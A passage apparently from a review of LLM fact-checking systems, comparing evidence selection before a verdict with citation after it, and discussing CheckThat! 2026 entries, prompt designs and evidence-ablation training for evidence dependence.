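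The task was also easier than ordinary fact-checking because every claim had sufficient evidence and no contradictory sources. Stopping early therefore carried little risk of missing an opposing fact. The study did not test whole documents, so it does not show how much a short extract improves on them.

### Selecting before the verdict and citing after it

A system can give readers a short extract without limiting what the verifier reads, by letting the verifier read long documents and then cite the sentences that support its verdict. A separate selection step could produce the same extract, but the extract would then be all the evidence the verifier had read.

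If selection comes before verification, the extract contains everything the verifier read from the store, so a reader can rule out the influence of any other retrieved passage. The extract may still be insufficient, the selector may have removed evidence for the opposite verdict, and the verifier may also have relied on its memory.

If the verifier cites evidence after reaching a verdict, it can consider everything in the documents, including contradictions. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine by searching for it in the source, but not that the quotation led to the verdict, because the model may have relied on a passage it did not cite.

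*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the model receives the verdict before it starts writing. Entrants in the competition are given a claim, the professional fact-checkers' verdict and a set of sources, and must produce a fact-checking article with citations. In this system, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters writes the article to fit that verdict. Accurate citations make the article easier to check, but they cannot show how the fact-checkers reached their conclusion.

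Other systems produce citations and verdict together. Under the CTU prompt, the model must write questions, answers and source numbers before the verdict, so it can base its decision on the evidence it has just written down. The prompt that Pavlíček and colleagues used for their single judges allows a "supported" verdict only when the cited passages establish the whole claim. If the model combines several passages, it must list at least two and use only those needed for the inference. These instructions encourage the model to choose evidence before it gives a verdict, but it may not follow them, and the uncited passages remain in its input.

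Neither approach guarantees that the verdict depends on the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a training method that removes evidence to discourage models from answering from memory. A model trained this way scored 99.06 on a FEVER measure of dependence on evidence, compared with 10.75 after ordinary training. Initial fact-checking performance remained relatively stable, so checking only the verdicts would hardly reveal the difference.

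The two approaches can be combined by letting one verifier read widely, then giving a second verifier only the claim and the sentences the first one cited. If the second verdict matches the first, those sentences are probably sufficient for a reader too. But this check cannot detect contrary evidence that the first verifier left out. For the claim about US greenhouse gas emissions, the totals for 2007 and 2017 could pass as support even if the first verifier had also read about the rise in 2018.
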